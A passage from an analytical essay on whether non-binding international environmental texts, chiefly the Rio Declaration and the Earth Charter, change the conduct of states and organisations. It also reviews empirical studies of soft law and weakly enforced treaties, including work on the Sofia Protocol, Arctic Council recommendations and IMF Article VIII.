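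The United States had been one of the fourteen but was unhappy with parts of the result. IISD, a research institute that reported on the talks, records that it was the only country unwilling to rule out reopening the substance of the text. No other country would support it, so it instead filed written reservations on Principles 3, 7, 12 and 23. It opposed a right to development and rejected any reading of Principle 7 that would reduce the responsibilities of developing countries. The other two concerned trade measures and the natural resources of people under occupation. Although the text was not binding and so created no legal obligations to reserve against, the American negotiators evidently thought the wording might matter later.

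### How vagueness bought agreement

Delegates agreed on Principles 10, 15 and 17 partly by adding limiting words. The table combines Foo's account of the negotiations with Wirth's comparison of the Declaration and earlier texts.

| Principle | Limiting words | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10: information, participation, justice | "appropriate access" to information | Allows governments to withhold some of it; delegates had rejected "all necessary information" as too broad |
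| 10 | "at the relevant level" | Leaves unclear whether the public may take part in international decisions |
| 15: precaution | "according to their capabilities" | Asks less of poorer states |
| 15 | "cost-effective measures" | Excludes measures that do not make economic sense |
| 17: environmental impact assessment | "as a national instrument" | Reassured developing countries that outsiders would not impose assessments on them |
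| 17 | "likely to have a significant adverse impact" | Sets a higher bar than earlier texts covering projects that "may" do harm |

Not all the changes weakened the text. Principle 15 says that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, scientific uncertainty "shall not" be a reason to postpone action. The Bergen Declaration, which European and North American ministers adopted in 1990, contained almost the same sentence with "should not". The Rio negotiators chose a firmer verb but limited the principle to cost-effective measures.

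Some of the compromises could be read in opposite ways. Foo thought that the phrase "as a national instrument" restricted Principle 17, whereas Wirth took it to mean that states must assess even projects whose effects stay within their own borders. Foo also noticed that the duty is circular, because it applies only to projects likely to do significant harm, but a government may need an assessment to find out which projects those are. The Declaration leaves so much to the state's own judgement that it is hard to say what would breach it. Anyone who wanted an enforceable rule had to supply the missing detail in a statute, treaty or judgment.

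### Impact assessment: from Principle 17 to the Pulp Mills judgment

A non-binding principle can become international law in two main ways. States can write it into a treaty, or it can become custom, which happens when states generally follow it because they believe the law requires them to. States can also enact the principle in their own statutes, which may contribute to custom if enough of them do so.

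Of the 26 principles in the 1972 Stockholm Declaration, the Rio Declaration's predecessor, Wirth found only one that lawyers widely regarded as customary international law by 1995. This was Principle 21, on states' responsibility not to damage other states' environments. Canada and the United States had said at Stockholm that the principle was already law, but its status was still disputed in 1991. Oscar Schachter, a scholar of international law whom Wirth quotes, objected that year that states generally do not prevent such damage, so the principle had not become state practice.

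An environmental impact assessment is a study of a proposed project's likely effects. Officials consider it before deciding whether to approve the project, but its findings do not bind them. The United Nations Environment Programme's 1987 guidelines listed what an assessment should contain, including alternatives to the project, ways to reduce the harm, and a public explanation of the final decision. Principle 17 says that states shall carry out assessments but does not specify any of these contents.

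National laws supplied much of what was missing. In early 1997 the United Nations Secretary-General reported new laws in Burkina Faso, the Seychelles and Finland, among many other countries. Courts in some countries had refused permits because the developer had done no assessment or a poor one. The Convention on Biological Diversity, a binding treaty that opened for signature at the Rio conference, also required its parties to introduce assessment procedures, though only "as far as possible and as appropriate".

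The International Court of Justice took longer. In 1995 one of its judges, Christopher Weeramantry, argued in a dissent that impact assessment had gained enough recognition for the Court to take notice of it. The Court took a similar view in April 2010, in the Pulp Mills case between Argentina and Uruguay, when it held that general international law may now require an assessment where a planned industrial activity risks significant harm across a border, especially to a shared resource such as a river.

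This rule is binding, but it is narrower than Wirth's reading of Principle 17 because it covers only harm across borders. The Court also let each state decide what an assessment must contain. It found that Uruguay had failed to inform and notify as its river treaty with Argentina required, but it did not find that the mill then in operation had caused unlawful pollution. It refused Argentina's request to have the mill dismantled, so the case did not change the project in dispute.

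### Precaution: national courts and the seabed opinion

Principle 15 reached national courts within two years. In New South Wales, the Land and Environment Court refused a licence after noting that nearly every recent international environmental agreement had referred to precaution. In 1994 the Supreme Court of Pakistan quoted Principle 15 in a case about a planned electricity station. The court thought it reasonable to take preventive measures without waiting for a conclusive finding on whether electromagnetic fields harm people.

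These judgments are closer to evidence of changed behaviour than a new treaty is, because a court with power over a particular project relied on the principle. They do not prove that the Declaration decided the cases. The Australian court cited international agreements in general, and judges can often reach the same result on other grounds. But a non-binding text can at least give a judge a respectable reason for ruling against a project, provided someone is able to bring the case.

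Treaties on climate change, fish stocks and dumping at sea also adopted the precautionary approach. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave an advisory opinion on the duties of states that sponsor companies to mine the international seabed. The mining regulations already required a precautionary approach, which made it binding for that activity. The chamber observed that many treaties had borrowed the wording of Principle 15, and that this had "initiated a trend towards making this approach part of customary international law".

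A trend towards custom does not show that precaution is already customary law. In the Pulp Mills judgment, which the chamber quoted, the International Court of Justice had said only that a precautionary approach "may be relevant" when interpreting a treaty. Francioni finds wide acceptance that states should not allow hazardous activities before assessing them. It is more doubtful whether they must forbid an activity that might do serious and irreversible harm. European Union law and some treaties include that stronger duty, but its status as custom remains contested. Precaution is therefore most firmly established as a procedural duty to assess hazardous activities before allowing them.

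### Information and justice: the Aarhus and Escazú agreements

Principle 10 provides for public access to environmental information, a chance to take part in decisions, and access to courts. It is a better test of the Declaration's influence than precaution (Principle 15) or impact assessment (Principle 17), because Wirth considered it a substantial innovation with little precedent in UN environmental practice. He thought the other two mostly confirmed a consensus that had been growing since Stockholm.

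Members of the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted a convention in Aarhus, Denmark, in 1998 that made the three parts of Principle 10 binding. Members of the public can bring complaints to its compliance committee, which they could not do under the Declaration. Francioni calls Principle 10 the blueprint for the convention. But Wirth traced the principle's wording to proposals from Western European states, which the Economic Commission had endorsed before Rio. The European Community had adopted a directive on access to environmental information in 1990. European governments had largely written a principle they already favoured and then bound themselves to it, which looks like selection. They might well have negotiated the convention without Rio.

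The Escazú Agreement, which Latin American and Caribbean countries adopted in Costa Rica in 2018, is better evidence of influence. It grew out of a declaration on applying Principle 10 that several governments in the region made at the Rio+20 conference in 2012, and it came into force in April 2021. It goes beyond Principle 10 by requiring states to protect people who defend the environment. According to Foo, some developing countries at the 1992 Rio conference feared that outsiders would use the promise of access to information as a pretext for "fact-finding" about human rights. A generation later, a group of mostly developing countries based a treaty on the same principle. However, the Aarhus Convention was also a model, and domestic campaigners had their own reasons to want such rights, so the Declaration was probably one cause among several.

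Governments know that non-binding texts can acquire legal force. Peter Sand, an official of the Rio conference whom Wirth quotes, observed that governments had become wary of declarations, which tend to "come back to haunt their authors". Third World Network, an advocacy group, reported that during the Rio+20 negotiations the United States, with support from Japan and Canada, wanted to delete words making the Rio principles the basis for implementing agreed commitments. Their objection suggests that they expected the words to have consequences.

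In July 2025, the International Court of Justice returned to several of the principles in an advisory opinion on states' climate change obligations. It confirmed that the customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm, which Principle 2 restates, applies to greenhouse gas emissions. It treated precaution, sustainable development, common but differentiated responsibilities and fairness between generations as guides to interpreting the law. The Declaration's ideas therefore have some influence over what binding duties require, even where they are not separate duties. The opinion is not itself binding, but governments and national courts give the Court's views considerable weight.

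### What the UN reviews found

The Secretary-General's 1997 report covered all 27 principles for the years 1992 to 1996. It looked mainly at whether the principles had entered national and international law, and gave examples rather than a full survey. An important source was a meeting the Dutch environment ministry organised in May 1996 on putting the principles into national legislation.

Impact assessment did best on this measure. The report found that over 70% of countries had adopted it, though this included informal guidelines as well as mandatory rules. Most states had passed or amended environmental laws since Rio, in line with Principle 11, and precaution was widely accepted as a basis for them. But progress on states' liability for environmental damage, the subject of Principle 13, had been limited. Governments had only partly put the polluter-pays principle into practice, and few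 national laws provided for consulting neighbouring countries about harmful projects.

The UN's project "Sustainable Development in the 21st Century" commissioned a second review for the twentieth anniversary, the *Review of Implementation of the Rio Principles* (2011), from Stakeholder Forum, a non-governmental organisation long involved in UN environmental conferences. Between May and November 2011, its researchers read academic literature, official reports and evaluations. They used the same template to assess how far countries had implemented each principle, what stood in the way and what might come next. The UN also asked for a traffic-light score for each principle. The reviewers acknowledged that their case studies were illustrative and that they lacked the time and resources to examine every example in full.

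Principle 1, which entitles people to "a healthy and productive life in harmony with nature", shows how hard such scoring is. They found many policies that served one half of it, such as the UN's development goals on poverty, sometimes at the expense of the other, but fewer that fulfilled both. Francioni was harsher in 2016, seeing no place where development had happened in harmony with nature, except possibly in indigenous and traditional communities. He named Principle 8, on reducing unsustainable production and consumption, as one of the most neglected.

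The principles that spread furthest in law mostly called for governments to add a procedure. Those that would have required governments to pay for damage or consume less spread much less. This fits the argument of Downs and colleagues that states readily comply with promises that require little change. Principle 10 fits less well, because it became two treaties even though providing access to information and courts can require a good deal of a government.

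Neither review compared what happened with what would have happened without the Declaration. The 1997 report acknowledged that national progress "cannot be solely attributed" to the Declaration, but said that recognition at Rio "can serve as a stimulus for action".

### Did Rio cause the spread of impact assessment?

Impact assessment is the strongest case of legal success, but the practice is much older than the Declaration. The United States introduced it in the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, recommended it in 1974, and the European Community required its members to adopt it in 1985. By 1992 the World Bank and several regional development banks had assessment procedures for the projects they financed. A poor country that wanted a loan for a dam therefore had a reason to learn the procedure even without the Declaration.

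The 70% figure for 1997 is little evidence of Rio's effect without an earlier figure to compare it with. If, hypothetically, 55% of countries had adopted assessment by 1992 and the share was already rising by 3 percentage points a year, it would have reached 70% by 1997 without Rio. The same objection applies to Shelton, who takes a spike in the number of environmental treaties after the conference as proof of its impact. Some of those treaties were probably under way already, and the public concern that produced the conference could also have produced the treaties.

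Event-history analysis is a more careful way to study how a law spreads. For each year, researchers take the countries that have not yet adopted the law and estimate which characteristics make a country more likely to adopt it next. David Frank, Ann Hironaka and Evan Schofer used this method in *The Nation-State and the Natural Environment over the Twentieth Century* (2000) to study impact-assessment laws and four other kinds of environmental activity, including national parks and environment ministries. They asked whether countries acted because of domestic conditions, such as pollution and the wealth to deal with it, or because the world had come to expect environmental protection of any proper state.

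The international explanation did better for all five activities. Countries became more likely to adopt them as environmental protection became more established in international organisations and agreements. This was particularly true of countries with many international ties and with domestic groups, such as scientific bodies, that could take up the idea. The pattern held after the researchers allowed for wealth and environmental damage. Hironaka's separate study of impact assessment, *The Globalization of Environmental Protection* (2002), also emphasised international influence.

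These results are good evidence that international norms, most of them non-binding, affect which laws states pass. They fit acculturation, in which states adopt what their peers expect. But the researchers measured the combined pressure of many conferences, organisations and treaties, which had been growing for decades. They did not isolate the Rio Declaration's effect, and would have found much the same if Principle 17 had only recorded a trend that Stockholm, the American law and the development banks had already started. Most plausibly, Rio added something to this pressure, though nobody has shown how much. The sociologist Frederick Buttel objected that laws and ministries of this kind may be largely symbolic and poor evidence of actual protection.

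### Did project proponents change what they built?

Buttel's objection can be tested by checking whether impact assessments lead project proponents to move a road, shrink a dam or abandon a mine. The law usually doesn't require such changes. In 1989 the US Supreme Court ruled that the American act forbids only uninformed decisions by government agencies, so an agency can document serious damage and still approve the project. The proponent also often pays for or prepares the study, and in 1992 Foo doubted that developers would produce reliable reports on their own, given their interests.

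Researchers who have examined individual decisions generally find that environmental assessment has a modest effect. For *The Effect of Environmental Assessment on UK Local Planning Authority Decisions* (1997), Christopher Wood and Carys Jones studied planning applications through case studies and interviews with the people involved. They concluded that assessment was influencing decisions gradually rather than transforming them. Stephen Jay and colleagues, including Jones and Wood, reviewed the international experience in *Environmental impact assessment: Retrospect and prospect* (2007). They described growing dissatisfaction with the procedure's relatively weak influence on development decisions, despite its worldwide adoption and ever stronger rules.

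These studies could underestimate or overestimate the effect of assessments. A developer who expects an assessment may choose a less harmful site before submitting any plans, and a researcher who compares the submitted plan with the approved one will miss that change. Officials and developers may also credit the assessment with improvements that ordinary planning rules would have required anyway. Nobody assigned assessments to projects at random, so the studies rely heavily on the judgement of people who took part.

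Even so, Principle 17 probably did not have a large effect on whether projects were built. Most early adopters would have had impact assessment without Rio, and where governments required it, proponents more often adjusted their projects than abandoned them. The effect was probably greatest in countries that adopted assessment partly because of international pressure and whose courts were willing to stop projects that had skipped it.

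## Endorsement records: what the Earth Charter's signatories did

The Rio Declaration affected conduct mainly through the statutes and treaties that governments based on it. Governments never jointly adopted the Earth Charter, so any effect it has had must have come mostly from the organisations that endorsed it. Nearly all the records of what those organisations did come from the Charter's promoters.

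### Drafting without governments

The Dutch government provided the first funding for the project that Strong and Gorbachev began in 1994. Steven Rockefeller, an American professor of religion and ethics, chaired the drafting committee, which worked from January 1997 until early 2000. *A Short History of the Earth Charter Initiative* reports 45 national committees and thousands of participants.

The consultation changed the text. One draft asked people to treat all living beings "with compassion". The Inuit Circumpolar Conference, which represents Arctic Inuit, could not accept this on behalf of hunting peoples, so the drafters changed the wording to "respect and consideration". According to Earth Charter International, which now runs the Initiative, the Conference fully supported the new wording and helped get the Charter translated into Danish and Greenlandic.

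People who help write a text may feel more obliged to live by it, as the socialisation account would predict. But they may also endorse it because it already says what they think, which is selection. Taking part also did not always lead to anything further. For example, the national committee that Ghana's environment ministry set up in 1999 was active only during the consultation.

### Johannesburg and the resolutions that followed

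The Initiative hoped to win formal recognition for the Charter at the United Nations' World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg in 2002. President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa cited the Charter in his opening address, several governments spoke in its favour, and a draft of the summit's political declaration mentioned it by name. On the last day, negotiators meeting in private deleted the reference but kept a phrase from the Charter's preamble about people's responsibility "to one another, to the greater community of life".

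Two international organisations gave the Charter some of the recognition that the summit had withheld. In 2003 UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, recognised it as an important ethical framework and encouraged member states to use it in teaching. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments, public agencies and non-governmental organisations, followed in November 2004. *Endorsement of the Earth Charter* (2004) accepted the Charter as "an ethical guide for IUCN policy" and committed IUCN to work towards implementing the Charter's principles in its 2005–2008 programme. It encouraged IUCN's members and states only to examine the Charter and decide what role it could play in their own policies.

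The American government members voted against even this resolution. The State Department said that it agreed with many of the Charter's goals but took issue with other propositions. The United States also had reservations at Rio, and both times it took a non-binding text seriously enough to resist it.

### Is the Charter becoming law?

Klaus Bosselmann, a law professor who advised the drafters, has argued that the Charter could become law without a treaty conference. Many of its principles, such as precaution and respect for human rights, already appear in treaties, and the Charter came out of a much wider consultation than diplomats usually hold. Bosselmann reasoned that if enough organisations endorsed it, its principles might gradually become binding, as custom can. He saw a precedent in Agenda 21, the non-binding action plan from the Rio summit, which many local governments cited when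 they wrote their own rules. His most ambitious claim was that global civil society can create a new kind of law without waiting for states.

In 2005 Bosselmann accepted that the Charter was not yet recognised as soft law, and thought a UN General Assembly resolution would be a decisive step. Earth Charter International now encourages policymakers to use the Charter "as a soft law document". The publications it recommends for this include one by Bosselmann, P. Brown and Brendan Mackey, who has co-chaired the organisation's council. Much of the argument for treating the Charter as soft law therefore comes from people close to the Initiative.

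The main objection to Bosselmann's case is that states never adopted the Charter. Customary law depends on the practice and beliefs of states, and an endorsement by a school or a city council is not evidence of either. The General Assembly at least voted for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the obvious example of a declaration that gained legal force. The Charter's overlap with existing treaties also weakens Bosselmann's case. A judge who wants to apply precaution can cite Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which is eight years older, so a judgment applying precaution would not be evidence of the Charter's influence. A ruling would be better evidence if it relied on something in the Charter that is missing from the Rio Declaration, such as concern for other forms of life regardless of their use to people.

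Costa Rica's judiciary has come closest to this. In 2008 it began drafting an ethics policy that includes the Charter as a document judges can use in their rulings, though permission to cite the Charter is not evidence that it has decided a case. Kyrgyzstan was about to endorse the Charter officially when a sudden change of power stopped it, which illustrates Brewster's point that a government's successors may not share its commitments.

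Outside the Initiative, Kauffman, Haas and colleagues (2025), who maintain a database of ecological law, credit the Charter with influence on education, policy and legal movements but call it "not a binding legal instrument". HOPE, an Australian group that supports the Charter, likewise describes it as a moral compass and "not environmental law" in its *Special Edition Newsletter on the Earth Charter* (2026). Whether the Charter counts as soft law depends first on whether only states can make soft law. If other parties can too, it depends on what the Charter's endorsers have promised.

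### What endorsers promise

The current campaign for endorsements began on 10 November 2020, according to Worldconnectors' *Earth Charter Endorsement*. Endorsers sign a statement, given in Earth Charter International's *Commit to the Earth Charter*, in which they "embrace the vision articulated in the Earth Charter" and "pledge to strive to turn this vision into reality". They undertake to do this by joining a worldwide partnership for justice, sustainability and peace, and by cooperating with one another to put the Charter's principles into practice in their daily lives, at work and as citizens.

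An endorser who pledges to strive promises only effort, and so could fail completely without breaking the promise. The undated petition *Think Globally* reproduces an older form, in which endorsers similarly promised effort, pledging "to work for the realization of the values and principles".

The organisation also expects endorsers to promote the Charter and follow its guidelines for action, to contribute to the movement through projects, and to implement the Charter in their professional and personal lives. An endorsing organisation could do a good deal towards the first two by holding talks about the Charter. Only the third clearly concerns how an endorser runs its own affairs, and for that one the endorser chooses which of the 77 main and supporting principles to work on.

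The terms include no fee, no duty to report and no procedure for removing an endorser who does nothing. Some voluntary programmes for companies check their members, so leaving out checks was a choice. The reputation condition depends on others noticing a breach, and the chance of that is close to zero because nobody is assigned to look and the wording makes a breach hard to recognise. Signing is also free, which makes the pledge nearly useless as a signal.

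### How many have endorsed

*A Short History* reports over 2,500 endorsing organisations by 2005 and 4,600 during 2006 and 2007. They included schools and universities, religious groups, businesses, professional bodies and, by about 2005, nearly 400 towns and cities. Earth Charter International's *Annual Report 2025* gives no total, although it marks the Charter's 25th anniversary and includes many other figures.

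These counts combine very different acts. The Initiative lists UNESCO as an endorser, but UNESCO's 2003 resolution "recognised" the Charter and left its use to member states. The Initiative also described the first 2,500 organisations as representing the interests of hundreds of millions of people, most of whom had presumably never heard of the Charter. When the US Conference of Mayors endorses a text, its member cities have not each agreed to do anything.

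Information about what endorsers did after signing tends to come from the endorsers themselves, and those that did nothing had no reason to report back. Earth Charter International reported in *Recent Endorsements to the Earth Charter* (2009) that it was continually receiving letters announcing endorsements, including one in which the Washington Ethical Society described its own efforts to promote the Charter.

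### What the Initiative counts as results

The Initiative reviewed its first five years in 2005. The internal part of the review, Rockefeller and Vilela's *Earth Charter +5 Progress Report* (2005), has chapters on finances, dissemination and endorsement, and the Initiative's work in fields such as education, community development, religion and business. Its editors were the chair of the drafting committee and the director of the secretariat. By then the Charter was available in 40 languages.

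Alan AtKisson, a sustainability consultant, carried out the external part. The conclusion from both parts was that the Initiative had achieved much and should continue, but that its management needed major reorganisation. The Initiative then appointed AtKisson as its executive director. His appointment doesn't make the findings wrong, but they concerned how well the organisation was run rather than whether endorsers had changed.

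The annual report for 2025 has more numbers:

| Activity in 2025 | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Anniversary gatherings in person | 4, with about 1,800 participants |
| Online courses | 14, with more than 200 participants |
| Webinars | 11, with more than 1,000 participants |
| Local dialogues for the COP30 climate conference | 34 reports, with more than 1,000 participants |
| Publications | 2 books, 2 magazine issues, 14 podcast episodes |
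| Schools newly accredited | 2 |

Nearly all of these are outputs, meaning things the organisation and its partners produced. A change in conduct would be something participants did differently afterwards, such as a school using less energy. The report does mention new projects and workshops that grew out of the courses, and quotes a German professor who was applying to speak about the Charter at conferences. These are real consequences, but they are mostly more activity about the Charter.

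Even outputs can be hard to count. The report's summary lists 4 million website visits, but a later page lists 67,695 clicks and about 4.7 million impressions. The 4 million figure seems to be a count of impressions, and an impression usually means only that a link appeared on someone's screen.

Earth Charter International has too few staff and too little money to check its endorsers. Its secretariat has four people, and its cash income in 2025 was $332,072. Spread across the 4,600 endorsing organisations of 2007, that would be about $72 each.

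The organisation does check schools that apply for a seal certifying how they teach sustainability, and it trains verifiers to assess them. Two schools were accredited in 2025, one in the United States and one in Germany, compared with thousands of endorsements of the Charter. This is consistent with the signalling model, which predicts that fewer parties will join when somebody checks, but the number may also be low because the seal is open only to schools and was still expanding into new languages.

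### A city, a school system and a company

Earth Charter International's country records contain more specific examples. The municipality of San José, Costa Rica's capital, endorsed the Charter and trained more than 1,800 of its staff in sustainability. That takes a lot of working time, so the city clearly did more than sign. The record does not show what the staff did differently, for example in buying supplies or handling waste. San José was also an unusually likely place for such training, because the Charter's secretariat was in Costa Rica and the country's president attended the national launch in 2000. Without the Charter, the city might still have trained its staff as part of another programme.

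Costa Rica's schools are a larger case. The ministers of education and environment agreed in 2001 to use the Charter as an educational tool. Between early 2005 and 2007, a project led by the secretariat in partnership with the education ministry distributed over 35,000 books for teachers and 100,000 for students. The Charter must have caused this in one sense, since the books were about it. But the Japanese embassy paid for the project, and without its money the ministers' declaration might have led to very little. The figures also measure only distribution, not how many teachers used the books or whether students behaved differently afterwards.

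The company, SIPT in Colombia, endorsed the Charter in 2013. To make the endorsement "more meaningful", it set up a programme to teach the Charter's aims to its employees' primary-school children. This is good evidence that an endorsement can lead to a further step, as the company apparently felt that signing alone was not enough. But the programme did not change the company's own business. The theory of shallow promises would predict this kind of step, because it costs little and is uncontroversial.

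In all three cases, endorsement or official support came before real activity, which was large in San José and the schools. None of the records includes measurements of environmental or social conduct before and after. The organisation also chose which stories to publish, though it acknowledged that some groups had become inactive.

### The comparison that is missing

Neither the annual report nor the country records compare endorsers with similar organisations that did not endorse. Cities would be good subjects for such a study, because hundreds have signed and many publish figures on energy and waste. A researcher could pair each endorsing city with a non-endorsing city of similar size and wealth whose municipal buildings had shown the same trend in energy use over the five years before the endorsement. The difference between the paired cities' trends over the next five years would be a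 first estimate of the effect of endorsing.

It could still be misleading. A newly elected mayor who cares about the environment might endorse the Charter and insulate the town hall in the same year, and the study would credit the Charter with the mayor's work. To avoid this, the Initiative could choose 800 cities that have not endorsed and invite a random half of them to do so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 25% of the invited cities endorse and 5% of the others do so unprompted. If the invited cities then cut their energy use by 2 percentage points more on average, the estimated effect of endorsing is:

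2 points ÷ (0.25 − 0.05) = 10 points

The division is necessary because the invitation changed the decision of only one city in five. The estimate also assumes that the invitation affected energy use only through its effect on whether cities endorsed.

Even this study might miss a modest effect. If cities' results vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the gap between the two groups of 400 would have to reach about 1.4 points to pass the usual statistical test. That corresponds to an effect of about 7 points on each city that endorsed the Charter because of the invitation. A pledge this vague probably has a smaller effect, if it has one. To detect an effect of 2 points, the Initiative would need thousands of cities or a much more persuasive invitation.

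## Studies of states under non-binding and weakly enforced agreements

Governments are easier to study than the organisations that endorsed the Earth Charter. They publish emissions figures, outside bodies rate their human rights records, and some comparable countries stay out of most agreements. Researchers can therefore make some of the comparisons that nobody has made for the Charter. Many of the agreements they have studied are binding but weakly enforced treaties, so the results show the effects of weak enforcement rather than of having no legal force. A non-binding text with the same provisions would probably have less effect.

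### Ambitious promises on the North Sea and air pollution

Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad (2006), in *Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms*, compared soft and hard law in efforts to protect the North Sea, reduce cross-border air pollution and limit fisheries subsidies. They found that governments agree on ambitious norms more easily in soft law. Guzman and Meyer would expect this, since breaking a non-binding promise has milder consequences. But Skjærseth and colleagues concluded that soft law's flexibility about who takes part and which sectors it covers mattered more than lower concern about compliance costs or the chance to avoid domestic ratification.

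In Sofia in 1988, governments agreed a binding protocol to hold their emissions of nitrogen oxides, air pollutants from engines and power stations, at or below 1987 levels by the end of 1994. Twelve Western European governments that wanted to do more signed a separate, non-binding declaration promising cuts of about 30% by 1998. They did not need to persuade anyone else to join. Norway was among those that missed that target.

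Binding agreements generally did better at getting norms implemented. Skjærseth and colleagues attribute this partly to governments preparing more thoroughly before they bind themselves, provided they don't weaken the targets along the way. Binding agreements also tend to have stricter verification and review, but soft-law bodies can set up the same procedures. Ambitious soft law also had an indirect effect by putting pressure on reluctant governments in later negotiations over binding rules. This worked best when the issue was politically prominent and governments roughly agreed about the risks.

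Norwegian farming is a harder test because compliance was expensive. In 1987 the North Sea states set a non-binding target of cutting the nutrients they released into sensitive waters by "in the order of" 50% by 1995. Norway dropped the qualifier when it made this a national goal. Agriculture was its largest source of nitrogen, and farmers resisted. The government planned a 50% tax on fertiliser in 1989, but the environmental and agricultural authorities cut the rate to a third of that in the final negotiations. Environmental officials later argued that the tax was too low to affect how much fertiliser farmers bought.

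Even so, the record from 1987 to 2007 suggests that a non-binding target can have a significant effect on costly policy when domestic conditions are favourable. The European Union adopted a binding directive on nitrates from farms in 1991, but EU policy hardly featured in Norway's 1992 action plan on nutrients, so the directive does not explain the early measures. A toxic algal bloom off the southern coast in 1988 might explain them, because it drew public attention to the problem. The declaration may have done more to set a target for the government than to motivate it to act.

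### Six recommendations from the Arctic Council

In *Soft Law, Solid Implementation?*, Soltvedt (2017) used documents and interviews to study what Norway did about six Arctic Council recommendations, three from a 2004 report on climate change and three from a 2009 report on shipping. The Council has eight member states and cannot bind or punish them. Soltvedt counted only actions that resulted from a recommendation, not policies that happened to match it, so the study measures the recommendations' effect rather than Norway's compliance with them.

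Soltvedt expected states to implement a recommendation better if it was precise, if they had to report on it, and if groups that had helped develop it then pressed for it or helped carry it out at home. Implementation was expected to be worse if the recommendation was politically difficult or economically costly.

| Recommendation | Precise | Reporting system | Outside groups active in Norway | Cost | Norway acted |
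| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help Arctic residents adapt to climate change | Yes | No | Yes | Low | Yes |
| Adapt the management of ecosystems and reduce risks | No | No | No sign | Low | Yes |
| Develop the Arctic sustainably | No | No | No sign | Political | No |
| Reduce air emissions from ships | No | Yes | Yes | Low | Yes |
| Develop a shared system for tracking ships | Yes | Yes | No sign | Low | Yes |
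| Survey indigenous peoples' use of the sea | No | Yes | Yes | Political | No |

Cost is the only column that matches the outcome in every row. Reporting kept the shipping recommendations on the Council's agenda, and outside groups sometimes helped, but neither was enough when the subject was controversial. The Saami Council, which represents the Saami people, lobbied for the survey of indigenous use. Officials replied that a committee on coastal fishing had already covered the subject in 2008, but that committee had not surveyed traditional use of the sea. The vague wording made it easier for officials to claim that the subject had been covered.

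Vagueness also had advantages. The recommendation on ship emissions named no measures, so Norway could use it to promote a ban on heavy fuel oil that other members would never have accepted in the text. But Norway had already banned that fuel in some nature reserves in 2007, so the recommendation changed its proposals to others rather than its domestic rules. The two climate recommendations led to a new national programme that mainly produced seminars, reports and advice.

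Six cases from one enthusiastic country can't establish a rule. Soltvedt also judged the survey's political difficulty partly by the disagreement over it, so this measure is not entirely independent of the outcome. Still, the pattern is what Downs and colleagues would predict, with governments acting on promises that require little of them. The fertiliser tax suggests that demanding promises can still succeed but are more likely to be scaled back in the final negotiations.

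Andresen, Skjaerseth and Wettestad (1995), in *Regime, the State and Society*, suggested that whether a government keeps an international promise probably depends more on conditions inside the country than on the agreement itself. A government may lack the will to act, or enough control over its own administration and industry. They also suspected that governments disguise inaction by choosing a convenient baseline year or manipulating data. Case studies can detect such disguises, but they cannot show how much an agreement changed the behaviour of a whole group of countries.

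### An air-pollution protocol and the directive behind it

Many statistical studies try to estimate that change using difference-in-differences, the before-and-after comparison used for the invented pledge of the twenty companies. This method removes the effect of anything that influenced participants and non-participants equally, such as a fall in the price of cleaner engines. But if something else affected only the participants, the estimate of the agreement's effect will include that too.

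Bratberg, Tjøtta and Øines (2003), in *Do voluntary international environmental agreements work?*, applied the method to the Sofia Protocol, using data from 25 European countries for 1980 to 1996. They estimated that the yearly reduction in participants' emissions was about 2.4 percent greater than it would have been without the Protocol. The Protocol legally bound the countries that ratified it, but it relied on managing and encouraging compliance, with little enforcement. The result therefore looked like good evidence that a weakly enforced agreement can change behaviour.

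However, many participants also belonged to the European Union, which had its own air-pollution directive and could enforce it. An invented example shows how this can mislead:

| Countries covered by | Change in emissions |
| --- | --- |
| Protocol and directive | −20% |
| Protocol only | −8% |
| Neither | −8% |

If the directive also covered half of the Protocol's participants, then participants as a whole cut their emissions by 14% on average, while non-participants cut theirs by 8%. The directive accounts for the whole 6-point difference, because countries with only the Protocol did no better than countries with neither.

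*The relative effectiveness of overlapping international institutions* uses a difference-in-differences analysis to compare the Sofia Protocol with an EU directive. It finds that the directive did more to reduce emissions, and that the Protocol's apparent effect came from the overlapping EU rules. The article suggests that the directive was likely more effective because the EU can enforce it. This is plausible but less certain than the main finding, because EU members differ from other European countries in more than the enforcement they face. The article also points to states' enthusiasm for regulating emissions as a factor.

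The question is not entirely settled, because *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?* found that the Sofia Protocol and two others led to sizeable reductions in emissions. It used the synthetic control method, which compares each participating country with a weighted average of other countries, for example 60% of one and 40% of another, chosen so that its emissions followed the same path before the agreement. The estimated effect is the difference between the two after the agreement. This method deals better with participants whose emissions were already on a different path. But matching emissions before the agreement does not by itself separate the effect of the Protocol from that of a directive introduced at about the same time. The study of the overlapping rules is therefore more direct evidence on whether the weaker instrument caused the reductions.

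### How selection can pass for effect

Signatories may also differ from others in ways that no researcher has recorded. The best-known dispute about this concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. Members that accept its obligations promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports. In 2000, the political scientist Beth Simmons found that members that had accepted them were less likely to impose such restrictions, even after allowing for the obvious economic reasons to do so. Because information about compliance is easy to obtain, the finding seemed to show that concern for their reputation leads states to comply.

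von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that the same figures would appear if Article VIII merely screened countries. A government that has already decided to open its economy may accept the obligation because keeping it will be easy. A researcher who allows for growth, trade and reserves still can't see that decision, and will credit the treaty with its results.

Von Stein jointly estimated which countries sign and which later impose restrictions. Some countries sign even though their recorded characteristics make signing unlikely. If those countries also comply better than expected, something unrecorded is probably causing both. Von Stein found considerable evidence of this, and concluded that the commitment did little to constrain governments beyond the effect of the conditions that had led them to sign.

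Simmons and Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They accepted that selection is a serious problem but argued that a treaty can both screen and constrain governments. A government may sign because it plans to comply, and later find it harder to change its mind because it signed. They also pointed out that von Stein's method needs strong assumptions about how the unrecorded factors are distributed. When they instead compared signatories with similar non-signatories, using matching, they found an effect close to the original one.

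Matching can only make countries similar in recorded characteristics, so it doesn't address von Stein's main worry. Von Stein's method does, but it depends on assumptions that nobody can fully check. Researchers studying the same countries and treaty could therefore disagree about whether the effect was large or close to zero. Studies of voluntary pledges usually have fewer participants and worse data, so they deserve at least as much doubt.

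### Do human rights treaties improve human rights?

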